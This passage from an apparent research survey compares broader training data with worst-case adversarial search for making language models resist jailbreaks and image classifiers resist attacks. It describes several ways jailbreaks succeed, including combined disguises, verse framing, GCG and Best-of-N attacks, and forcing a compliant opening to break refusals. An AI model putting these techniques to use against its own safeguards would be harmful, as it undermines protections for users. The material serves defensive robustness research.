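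Attackers can also combine disguises. Fifty families make 1,225 possible pairs, and if all the pairs were equally common, 200 random examples would miss about 85% of them. Wei and colleagues found that three simple techniques succeeded against GPT-4 22%, 25% and 34% of the time separately, and 56% of the time when combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that combining techniques can work even when a model resists each one separately. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models a contest between a defender and an attacker who hides intent by combining skills, and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages.

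### Whether families share structure

Supporters of coverage can reply that the calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that learning to refuse one family teaches a model nothing about the others. If most jailbreaks suppress the same internal signal that a request is harmful, a model that learns to keep this signal when a request is written in verse may also keep it when the request is presented as fiction. Fifty families might then behave like five, and an attacker would have far fewer gaps to find.

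*AttentionSwitch* (2026) offers some support for this view. Its defence adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.58% of attacks on average when trained on undisguised harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks together, and 96.44% when trained only on undisguised requests with the other settings unchanged. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave the highest rejection rate, 98.32%.

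This result answers the objection but somewhat weakens the coverage argument. If a model can learn from undisguised requests to resist disguised ones, adding more disguises to the data helps little. Coverage matters most when families share enough structure for a moderate number of examples to protect against the rest, but not so much that one family is enough. It is also unclear whether the result applies to ordinary safety training, which changes a model differently.

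An earlier study, *Rapid Response* (2024), found a similar transfer in a separate model that screens prompts. Researchers fine-tuned the screening model on a few examples of new jailbreaks and many generated variants. Jailbreaks unlike those in the training data also succeeded less often, with only a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

Other evidence suggests that attack methods share only limited structure. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different attack methods exploit different features of a seven-billion-parameter model's activations. Protection against one method may therefore do little against another.

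Research on broader good behaviour is similarly mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models given extra training on aligned documents behaved differently from those trained on misaligned documents in tests close to the documents, but that this difference disappeared in more distant tests. In June 2026, OpenAI also reported that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour and made models harder to steer toward harm with adversarial prompts. Neither project tested refusal training on a wider range of jailbreaks, so both bear only indirectly on the reply.

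A direct test would be to train models on different numbers of families of disguises, keeping the number and difficulty of examples the same, and then attack them with families left out of training. The held-out families should differ in kind from the trained ones, since training on one style of verse would probably protect against another. The test should also include combinations of disguises that the model has seen only separately.

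Results for each held-out family matter more than the average, because an attacker will use whichever attack works best. With ten equally weighted attacks, an average rejection rate of 96.4% could mean that nine always fail and the tenth succeeds 36% of the time. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this by using five held-out families. In its results, training on a single fixed family generalized less well than training on varied prompts from a learned attacker.

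## The case that each corrects a different error

Hu and colleagues argue that broader training data and worst-case search correct different errors, so neither can replace the other. A model fails on some requests because its training set contained nothing like them, and on others because the search missed a damaging change to a request that was in the set.

### Splitting the risk

Let $\ell(\theta,x,y)$ be the robust loss, the worst-case loss that the inner maximization looks for. The population robust risk averages it over the distribution $D$ of real inputs. The empirical robust risk averages it over the $n$ examples in the training set:

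$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

Hu and colleagues let $y$ be a harmful answer and $x$ a prompt that leads to it, so the loss is high when the model assigns $y$ a higher probability than a refusal.

A developer wants a low population risk but can't compute even the empirical one, because the search only approximates the maximum. Let $R_{\text{found}}$ be the average loss at the changes the search actually found. Then, for any fixed weights,

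$$R_{\text{pop}}=R_{\text{found}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{data error}}.$$

Suppose attacks succeed on 5% of the training prompts, a perfect search would succeed on 15%, and the rate on real prompts is 40%. The search error is then 10 points and the data error is 25. Hu and colleagues believe that earlier methods handled the search error fairly well but neglected the data error. Both errors are defined for one set of weights. Training on new data changes the weights and can change both errors, so the combined gain from better data and better search may not equal the sum of their separate gains.

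The data error can be large. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier against pixel changes found by searching for ones that fool it. Under attack, the classifier labeled nearly all its training images correctly, but only 47% of new images. They also studied two overlapping clusters of points in $d$ dimensions. One example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier there, but a robust one can need a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the training algorithm, so a better search would not remove the need for more data.

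### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues link the two errors to two kinds of prompt. A data-specific prompt is likely to precede a harmful answer in the natural distribution of text. Language models learn from much of the same text, so such a prompt tends to work on many of them. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to lead to harm under the natural distribution but does so in one particular model, and it generally fails on others. Past-tense requests are data-specific, and Hu and colleagues classify GCG and Best-of-N attacks as model-specific. When they tried attacks made for one Llama model on five other models, Inpainting prompts transferred much better than GCG or Best-of-N attacks.

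This definition combines two properties that don't always occur together. Harmful requests written as poems must be very rare in ordinary text, yet the same poems worked on models from many companies. An attack found by searching against one model can also exploit something that other models share. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial images to patterns in the data that do predict the label but that tiny changes can disrupt. Any classifier trained on that data may rely on them.

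How well an attack transfers to other models seems to depend a good deal on whether the search changes the input or the model's internal representation. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) considered two networks that compute the same function, but the internal representation of one is a random rotation of the other's. A change to the input harms both equally. A change optimized against the first network's internal representation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and with 4,096 dimensions its typical effect on the second is about 1/64 of its effect on the first. Their experiments broadly agreed with this analysis. Optimized embeddings mostly failed to transfer between language models, while a single optimized text suffix could have a success rate anywhere from 0% to 100% on models it was not built for.

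In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) likewise found that a jailbreak's transfer to another model depends on how strong it is against its original target and how similarly the two models represent text. The difference between data-specific and model-specific is therefore better understood as one of degree, and embedding and latent perturbations are close to the model-specific extreme.

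The distinction still helps explain some failures. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) examined a model trained on natural-language adversarial prompts and found it weaker against GCG. Hu and colleagues would expect this from training that reduces only the data error. But *Risk Under Pressure* attributes this weakness to a mismatch between the training distribution and the attack. That is a coverage explanation, so the result fits both accounts.

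### The fidelity theorem

If developers have neglected the data error rather than the other one, they could reduce it by training on prompts from a generator that imitates the real distribution. Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model as the generator and prove a bound on how misleading this substitute for the real distribution can be.

The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For each harmful answer, take the distance between the real distribution of prompts leading to it and the generator's distribution. Let $e$ now stand for an upper limit on the average of these distances over harmful answers. If the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

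$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{gen}}(\theta)\big|\le 2Me,$$

where $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the robust risk on the generator's prompts. The proof is short. Moving a small share of probability from one prompt to another changes the loss on that share by at most $2M$, the distance from $-M$ to $M$. Moving a share $e$ therefore changes the average by at most $2Me$.

With $M=1$ and $e=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. For example, suppose 90 of 100 generated prompts match 90 of 100 real ones. In the worst case, the ten unmatched generated prompts each have a loss of $-1$ and the ten unmatched real prompts each have a loss of $+1$, so the total loss is 20 higher on the real set and the average is 0.2 higher. A model with a risk of $-0.8$ on generated prompts could have a risk anywhere from $-1.0$ to $-0.6$ on real ones. An attack success rate ranges only from 0 to 1, so by the same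 reasoning it can differ by at most $e$. A rate of 5% on generated prompts could mean up to 15% on real ones.

That is a statement about averages, and an attacker could concentrate on the missing tenth. The theorem also assumes an exact maximum and an unlimited supply of generated prompts, whereas Hu and colleagues train on sixteen prompts per harmful behaviour. Their actual loss is a difference of log-probabilities, which is unbounded, so a developer has to clip it at $M$. With $M=10$ and the same $e$, the bound rises to 2.

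The filter for effectiveness causes a further problem because it keeps only sixteen of every 1,000 generated prompts. If scores rarely tie, the prompts it keeps come from a region containing only 1.6% of the generator's output, so the filtered distribution is at a distance of about 0.98 from the unfiltered one. The real distribution must then be at least 0.49 away from one of them, which means the generated prompts imitate the real ones poorly either before filtering or after it. Filtering may well improve robustness, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

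### Why the distance is hard to measure

Nobody has a representative sample of the prompts that lead to each harmful answer. Companies see the attacks their own users attempt, but their logs don't include the new ways attackers will find to disguise requests.

Even with samples, the number of possible prompts is a serious obstacle. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) cites a result that comparing two unknown distributions over $m$ outcomes in total variation takes on the order of $m/\log m$ samples. For the roughly $10^{90}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, that is more than $10^{87}$ samples. The structure of language could greatly reduce this number, but only if someone can describe that structure well enough to use it.

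A developer can more easily show that $e$ is large. Suppose a detector tries to tell generated prompts from real ones. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random generated prompt as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that, at total variation distance $t$, no detector can exceed

$$\frac12+t-\frac{t^2}{2}.$$

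At $t=0.1$ the ceiling is 0.595, barely better than guessing. A detector that reached 0.9 would show that the distance is at least 0.55, but a failed detector would show very little, since a better one might succeed. The detector also has to judge one prompt at a time. As *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) points out, the distance between batches of samples approaches 1 as the batches grow, however similar the two sources are.

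Generated data can help even when $e$ is close to 1. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, had earlier proved a similar bound for images. A small network in their experiments could tell synthetic images from real ones almost perfectly, so the total variation distance was nearly as large as possible. Adding the synthetic images to adversarial training still raised accuracy under attack by up to 7.5 points. Their bound instead uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the images would have to move to match real ones, so a synthetic cat with slightly wrong fur counts as close to a photograph. Applying this to text would require an agreed measure of how far apart two prompts are in meaning. Even for images, Sehwag and colleagues found the distance hard to compute from samples.

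### An error outside the split

Both risks are defined for a given loss. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that this leaves out a third problem, which is what answer the model learns to give. Hu and colleagues' method rewards a fixed refusal and penalizes a fixed harmful answer, but a model can begin to comply in many other ways. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after beginning to comply and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour at each point in an answer can vary independently, which is not true of real networks.

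Their measurements nevertheless suggest that the problem is real. They gave undisguised harmful requests to a 14-billion-parameter model trained with Hu and colleagues' method, and 99.66% of its 100,000 answers were identical. When they forced the model to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly, though it usually broke down instead of complying. Worst-case optimization could address this problem if a forced opening counted as another change the attacker may make. The perturbation set would then have to cover answers as well as prompts.

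### Two ends of a scale

On a weaker version of Hu and colleagues' view, data and search differ only in degree. Every perturbation that a search finds becomes a new training input, so searching produces data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial training as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs". Hu and colleagues' filter is also a search, even if it uses no gradient.

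Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) introduced *MaxUp*, a method between varied training data and worst-case optimization. It makes $m$ random copies of each example and trains only on the copy with the highest loss. With $m=1$ this is ordinary data augmentation, and as $m$ grows it approaches a search for the worst case. For small Gaussian noise, they proved that training on the worst copy adds a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input, while averaging over the copies adds no such penalty to first order. The penalty grows only with $\sqrt{\log m}$, so doubling its value at 10 copies takes about 10,000 copies.

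The scale is extremely long when measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected distribution from the original. The usual formula for choosing the best of $n$ samples, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, gives 5.9 for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million, although *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it can be far from the true value. In the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, picking out the single worst pattern of signs takes a divergence of $10{,}000\log 2\approx 6{,}931$, far more than sampling can achieve. But if one rewording in fifty works, finding a successful one takes a divergence of only $\log 50\approx 3.9$. The deflationary view is therefore quite reasonable for reworded prompts, but for embedding perturbations the difference in degree is so large that it might as well be a difference in kind.

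Developers can also move along the scale without creating new inputs. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept an existing method's prompts and embedding search and changed only how much each attacked example counts. Their objective gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight at $\tau=10$ and 88% at $\tau=1$. A very large $\tau$ recovers the plain average, and a very small one trains almost entirely on the worst example. On one model, this reweighting lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, though the test used only 40 harmful requests. The improvement is hard to attribute to fixing either of the errors Hu and colleagues describe, because the reweighting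 changed neither the coverage of the data nor the search around each example.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations for the control runs. Full adversarial training on the original prompts is the point of comparison.

| View | No-attack control | Random-noise control | Varied-data arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search does the work | Much less robust than full training | Little better than the no-attack control | Still much less robust than full training |
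| Coverage does the work | About as robust as full training against unfamiliar kinds of request | About the same as the no-attack control | More robust than full training against unfamiliar kinds of request |
| Each corrects a different error | Vulnerable to both data-specific and model-specific attacks | Nearly as vulnerable as the no-attack control | Resists data-specific attacks but not model-specific ones |

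The no-attack control is the best test of whether robustness comes from search or coverage, because supporters of coverage expect robustness to fall little when the search is switched off. The varied-data arm is the better test of Hu and colleagues' view, which their own run without the search roughly supports. Researchers have to report that arm's results separately for each kind of attack, because an average across GCG and rewritten requests could be the same under all three views.

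Noise matters most for the deflationary version. If data and search lie on one scale, random perturbations should give a small part of the benefit, and keeping the worst of several random draws should give slightly more. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors on noisy and adversarial images have the same underlying cause, which is some reason to expect this pattern for images. If a noise control did no better than the no-attack control, that would be weak evidence against a single scale, because the predicted benefit may be too small to detect in thousands of dimensions.

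Supporters of coverage could explain away almost any result by counting searched inputs as extra coverage, so the table excludes them from coverage.

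## Can noise or augmentation replace the search in image models?

Random noise can make an image classifier harder to attack, but in direct comparisons, searching for worst cases has given more protection. Image models are well suited to testing this because researchers can define the set of allowed perturbations exactly, use noise and search on the same pictures, and sometimes prove how robust the resulting classifier is. Most of these comparisons date from 2019 and 2020, and later work has mainly changed how researchers explain the results.

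The experiments measure the size of an attack in two ways. Some limit the change to each colour value, so an attack of size 8/255 can move every value in the picture by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Others limit the length of the whole change, treated as a vector, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attack of length 1 can move a single value from one end of its range to the other, or move about 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

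### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues start with a classifier whose errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, as they do for any linear classifier. Take an image that it labels correctly and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. Whether a noisy copy crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it straight towards the boundary. That movement follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many colour values the image has. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies lands on the wrong side, the distance to the nearest error is

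$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point below which a share $\mu$ of the standard bell curve lies.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$. The lowest 1% of the bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the nearest error is $2.33\times0.1\approx0.23$ from the original image. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy is $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.54$ from the original. A change about a twenty-fourth as long as typical noise can therefore alter the label if it is in the right direction, even though the classifier labels 99% of noisy copies correctly.

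The formula also suggests that training with larger noise might replace the search. To double the distance to 0.46 at the same noise level, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million, and training would almost never encounter errors that rare. But the distance also doubles if the classifier has a 1% error rate at twice the noise level. Large noise makes errors common enough for training to correct them. Noise of the same length as the attack or shorter would be useless here, as in the earlier linear example, so a random-noise control matched to the attack's size can fail even where much larger noise would help.

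Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues searched several networks for the nearest errors, the distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction for most test images. One exception was a panda from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At $\sigma=0.08$ the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle, so with a flat boundary the nearest such error would be about 0.25 away. A search aimed at that label found an error 0.19 away, but a search that accepted any wrong label found one 0.024 away.

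For images that already contain Gaussian noise, a theorem links the error rate to the distance to the nearest error. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No training method can push errors further than this from typical noisy images without also reducing the error rate in noise.

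### Noise training and adversarial training compared

Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained with noise of up to $\sigma=0.4$ and with the adversarially trained classifier released by Mądry and colleagues. Both kinds of training increased noise tolerance and the distance from an input to the nearest error. Noise training improved tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. In tests with a 100-step search, noise training improved accuracy moderately and adversarial training improved it more. They report these accuracies only as curves, so the exact gap is hard to state.

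The adversarially trained classifier also departed furthest from the half-space formula. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise, so the search seems to have produced some robustness that noise tolerance alone doesn't explain.

Noise training may fall short partly because it lacks data. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained at $\sigma=0.15$ correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. More training photographs might have narrowed that gap without any search.

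On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the link between resisting noise and resisting attacks does not hold. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier resists small attacks, but at $\sigma=0.3$ it labelled only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained classifier apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which protects against small changes but fails under large ones. Such a classifier is far from linear, so Ford and colleagues treat it as a special case.

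### Adding a search to noise

A defence called randomized smoothing allows a stricter comparison because it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, trained an ordinary network on noisy images and then used noise again when classifying. Their smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the network gives the top label to a share $p_A$ of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$, no change shorter than

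$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result.

The proof works for any network. Among networks with the same accuracy on noisy copies, the one whose majority would shrink fastest as the image moves is linear, so the formula resembles the one for half-spaces. With two labels, $\sigma=0.1$ and 99% of noisy copies labelled correctly, $R$ is again 0.23, which is the distance to a linear classifier's nearest error. The smoothed version of any network with the same accuracy on noisy copies has no error closer than that.

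Nobody can compute the two shares exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate them by sampling. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. They kept the smoothing scheme and added a search to the training. For each training image, they searched for the small change that most reduced the average probability of the correct label across noisy copies, then trained the network on noisy versions of the changed image.

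The comparison is nearly controlled because Salman and colleagues used the same network designs, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules as Cohen and colleagues, and on ImageNet the same number of passes through the data. The table gives certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate that no attack up to the given length can change the label.

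| Test images | Attack length | Noise only | Noise and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 43% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Noise alone gives substantial certified robustness, especially against small perturbations on ImageNet. Adding the search raises certified accuracy by 6 to 16 points, and roughly doubles it or more against the largest perturbations.

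These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Salman and colleagues report the best model for each attack length, and on CIFAR-10 they chose from up to 640 combinations of settings. The noise-only figures come from just a few noise levels. They also changed the number of training passes on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet test used 500 images, so a gain of seven points is 35 images. Still, selection can't explain most of the improvement. At a noise level of 0.25, seven of the eight ImageNet models trained with a search beat the noise-only model against attacks of length 0.5. The eighth, which trained on very large attacks, fell to 45%.

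Salman and colleagues also tried searching for changes that fool the underlying network instead of the smoothed classifier, then adding noise to the changed images. Certified accuracy was noticeably lower than when the search targeted the smoothed classifier. Both versions train on images altered by both a search and noise, so the benefit can't come only from having more kinds of perturbed image. It also matters that the changes are bad for the classifier people will actually use.

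On ImageNet, a search of one or two steps was enough. On CIFAR-10, estimating the search direction from a larger number of noisy copies tended to help. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 81% for attacks of length 0.25, but left it at 18% for attacks of length 2.

Every model in the comparison also uses noise when classifying, so the results show what a search adds to smoothing but not how much robustness noisy training would give an ordinary classifier.

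### A one-step search and its collapse

If a one-step search can work, some of the computation in adversarial training may be unnecessary. Mądry and colleagues had found that one-step training fails completely against a multi-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, fixed this by starting the search at a random point in the perturbation set instead of at the original image, and then taking a single gradient step.

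They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for attacks of size 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step search, restarted ten times.

| Search used in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 38.86% |
| One step from a random point | 44.01% |
| The same, with a step 25% longer | 46.06% |
| The same, with a step twice as long | 0.00% |
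| Seven steps | 50.69% |

The best one-step version gave about nine-tenths of the robustness of seven-step training in 12 minutes instead of 69. Wong and colleagues conclude that rough approximations to the inner maximization are good enough for training, though not for testing.

The zeros come from catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly drops to zero partway through training, even on the training images. Because the drop is so sudden, a developer can detect it on a small batch and stop training in time, which is how early stopping preserved 38.86% accuracy.

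The random start seems at first to support the case for varied training data. Without it, a single step from the original image moves every colour value by the full allowed amount or not at all, so training never includes the changes in between. Wong and colleagues suggest that the random start works by adding these intermediate changes, and that training examples need to span the whole range of allowed changes.

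*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, which is that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller on average. A one-step search works better over short distances, as Mądry and colleagues had noted.

The results in the table fit both explanations. Suppose each colour value may move by at most $\varepsilon$. The search starts at a uniformly random point between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, steps by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, and cuts off anything beyond the limit. Half of the values end at the limit and the rest end evenly spread between 0 and $\varepsilon$, so the average movement is $0.75\varepsilon$. With a step of $1.25\varepsilon$, the average rises to about $0.86\varepsilon$. With a step of $2\varepsilon$, every value ends at the limit wherever it started. The double-length step therefore removes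 the variety and raises the average movement to $\varepsilon$, so either explanation would predict that training collapses.

Later experiments count against variety as the main cause. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a run without random starts that switched to a multi-step search for a few batches whenever a collapse began. It kept recovering and ended up robust, while training with random starts collapsed permanently after around 15,000 batches. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th but didn't prevent it. Random starts also help less against larger attacks. At a perturbation size of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% accuracy with one step from a random start and 30.65% with ten steps.

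A more recent comparison isolates the effect of randomness better because it includes attacks small enough that plain one-step training doesn't collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of complementary attacks. At an attack size of 2/255, one-step training reached 74.72% accuracy without randomness, 71.47% with a random start and 73.14% with a method that adds stronger noise. At 4/255, the figures were 61.58%, 54.85% and 59.81%. Randomness somewhat weakens the defence when there is no collapse to prevent, perhaps because it makes the training attacks smaller.

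All of these runs use some search. Even the random-start method follows the current model's gradient at every update. It is therefore evidence that a search using little compute can provide most of the robustness of one using much more, but not that noise alone is enough.

### When a defence hides its errors

A classifier can survive an attack because it has few errors near the original input, or because the attack fails to find them. One cause of such failure is gradient masking, where a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients to follow. For example, a classifier may become so confident that its loss rounds to exactly zero. The gradient is then zero too, so a search that follows it cannot progress, even though a tiny change to the input might cause an error.

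*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several ways a defence can make gradients unreliable for an attacker. The defence may contain an operation with no meaningful gradient, or add randomness that changes the gradient on every run. Training can also produce a network whose gradients point the wrong way. A collapsed one-step classifier behaves similarly, since it resists the one-step search used in training but not a longer one.

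Masking is a particular worry for defences that use noise, and it still misleads researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the loss surface of an image defence with random pre-processing was full of spikes that would trap a gradient search. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, although one significant trap remained. Two existing tests would have revealed the problem in the original evaluation.

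Passing such tests doesn't prove robustness either. Many researchers had come to assume that a defence with none of five warning signs didn't rely on gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, constructed a defence that does rely on it but shows none of the signs.

Ford and colleagues suggest testing defences with random noise as an additional check, because it takes little compute and doesn't rely on gradients. They tested several published ImageNet defences already known to mask gradients, and none did better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network. But the check can raise false alarms. The adversarially trained MNIST classifier would fail it, even though it does resist small attacks.

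Masking could affect some comparisons in this section more than others. Randomized smoothing is safe from it, because its certificates don't depend on any attack. Wong and colleagues also checked their one-step method on small MNIST networks with a solver that can rule out every attack of a given size. The solver verified 96.8% of digits after one-step training and 96.7% after multi-step training. The larger CIFAR-10 networks have no such check, and their measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. The new method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reached 51.31% accuracy at 8/255 against a 50-step search, but only 42.43% against AutoAttack.

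The same caution applies to a recent result that favours noise, because a defence that injects randomness can make gradients unreliable. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a certificate. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes adding noise to a network's internal activations, with the noise shaped to match how those activations vary when the input changes. Noise shaped by responses to adversarial images gave about as much robustness as noise shaped by responses to images with random Gaussian noise, though the adversarial version did slightly better against smaller attacks by an adversary with full access to the network. Noise shaped by responses to other natural changes to the images gave less protection than the Gaussian version. If these results hold up, this method largely doesn't need a search to choose the shape of the noise.

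### Robustness passed on through data

A developer might also run the search once, store the results as data, and let everyone else train normally. Ilyas and colleagues tested something close to this by building a "robust dataset" from CIFAR-10. They first trained a classifier adversarially. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer as the training image, and gave it the training image's label. They aimed to keep only the patterns the robust classifier relied on and to make all others useless for predicting the label.

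They then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way, with no search, and attacked it on normal test images.

| Training | Attack length 0.25 | Attack length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on the robust dataset | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on a dataset built from an ordinary classifier | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.48% | 70.90% |

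Against the shorter attack, changing the data gave a little over half the improvement of adversarial training. When Ilyas and colleagues tried stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, accuracy fell by at most two points. The dataset also worked for networks with a different design from the one that produced it, so it wasn't just storing that network's weights.

Supporters of the data explanation can fairly take this as evidence that ordinary training doesn't inherently produce fragile classifiers, since suitable images can make a classifier much more robust without any attacks in training. But it isn't evidence that more varied data produces robustness, because the new dataset represents no wider range of pictures than the original, and Ilyas and colleagues describe it as containing less information.

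The control in the third row is the best reason to credit the search. It uses the same procedure with an ordinary classifier as the source and gives almost no robustness. The robustness therefore came from the search used in the source classifier's adversarial training, even though it was transferred through data. The experiment doesn't rule out building an equally good dataset without a search, but it doesn't show how.

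The new classifier also lost a good deal of robustness on images it wasn't trained on. Under the shorter attack, it was 77.33% accurate on the robust training images, 62.49% on unseen images altered in the same way, and 48.27% on normal test images (the last figure matches, to within rounding, the one for the version that started from random noise). Some of the loss therefore comes from a failure to generalize, and some from the difference between altered and normal images.

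The loss is much worse against larger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a cap on how much the attack could change each colour value. At 3/255, ordinary training on the robust dataset gave 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on normal images and 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, ordinary training on the robust dataset gave 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

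At 8/255, most successful attacks on a classifier trained on the robust dataset exploited patterns that other classifiers also learn, rather than quirks of its own weights. Crawford and colleagues tested this by checking whether the attacks also affected four copies of the classifier trained from different random starting weights, and about 90% clearly did. They then used the classifier to build a second dataset, whose images looked more like those derived from an ordinary classifier than those derived from a robust one. They conclude that fragile patterns had re-emerged during ordinary training. This can happen because a robust pattern can contain many fragile ones, and ordinary training doesn't stop a network from relying on them.

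Results from other kinds of training support the same conclusion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on robust features without labels and found that the networks were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) introduced a way to compress a training set so that ordinary training on the compressed set gives some robustness. Later users can skip the search, but the method still needs one, because it uses adversarial training to produce the compressed data.

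## Where broader data helps image models

Broader data is more useful to image classifiers against damage that nobody designed, such as blur or fog, than against perturbations chosen by an attacker. To resist an attacker, classifiers need a search for harmful perturbations somewhere in their training, or data that an earlier search helped to build. More images make adversarial training much more effective, but they don't remove the need for the search. For groups that are rare in the training set, a better balance of examples does nearly as well as worst-case optimization.

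### Blur, noise and weather

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the standard tests of how well image classifiers handle accidental damage to images. Each applies 15 corruptions, including sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the original test images at five levels of severity. Every classifier is tested on the same corrupted images, which are not chosen to target its particular weaknesses. By convention, developers keep the 15 corruptions out of their training data, so, as with a held-out attack, the classifier is tested on something it was not trained on.

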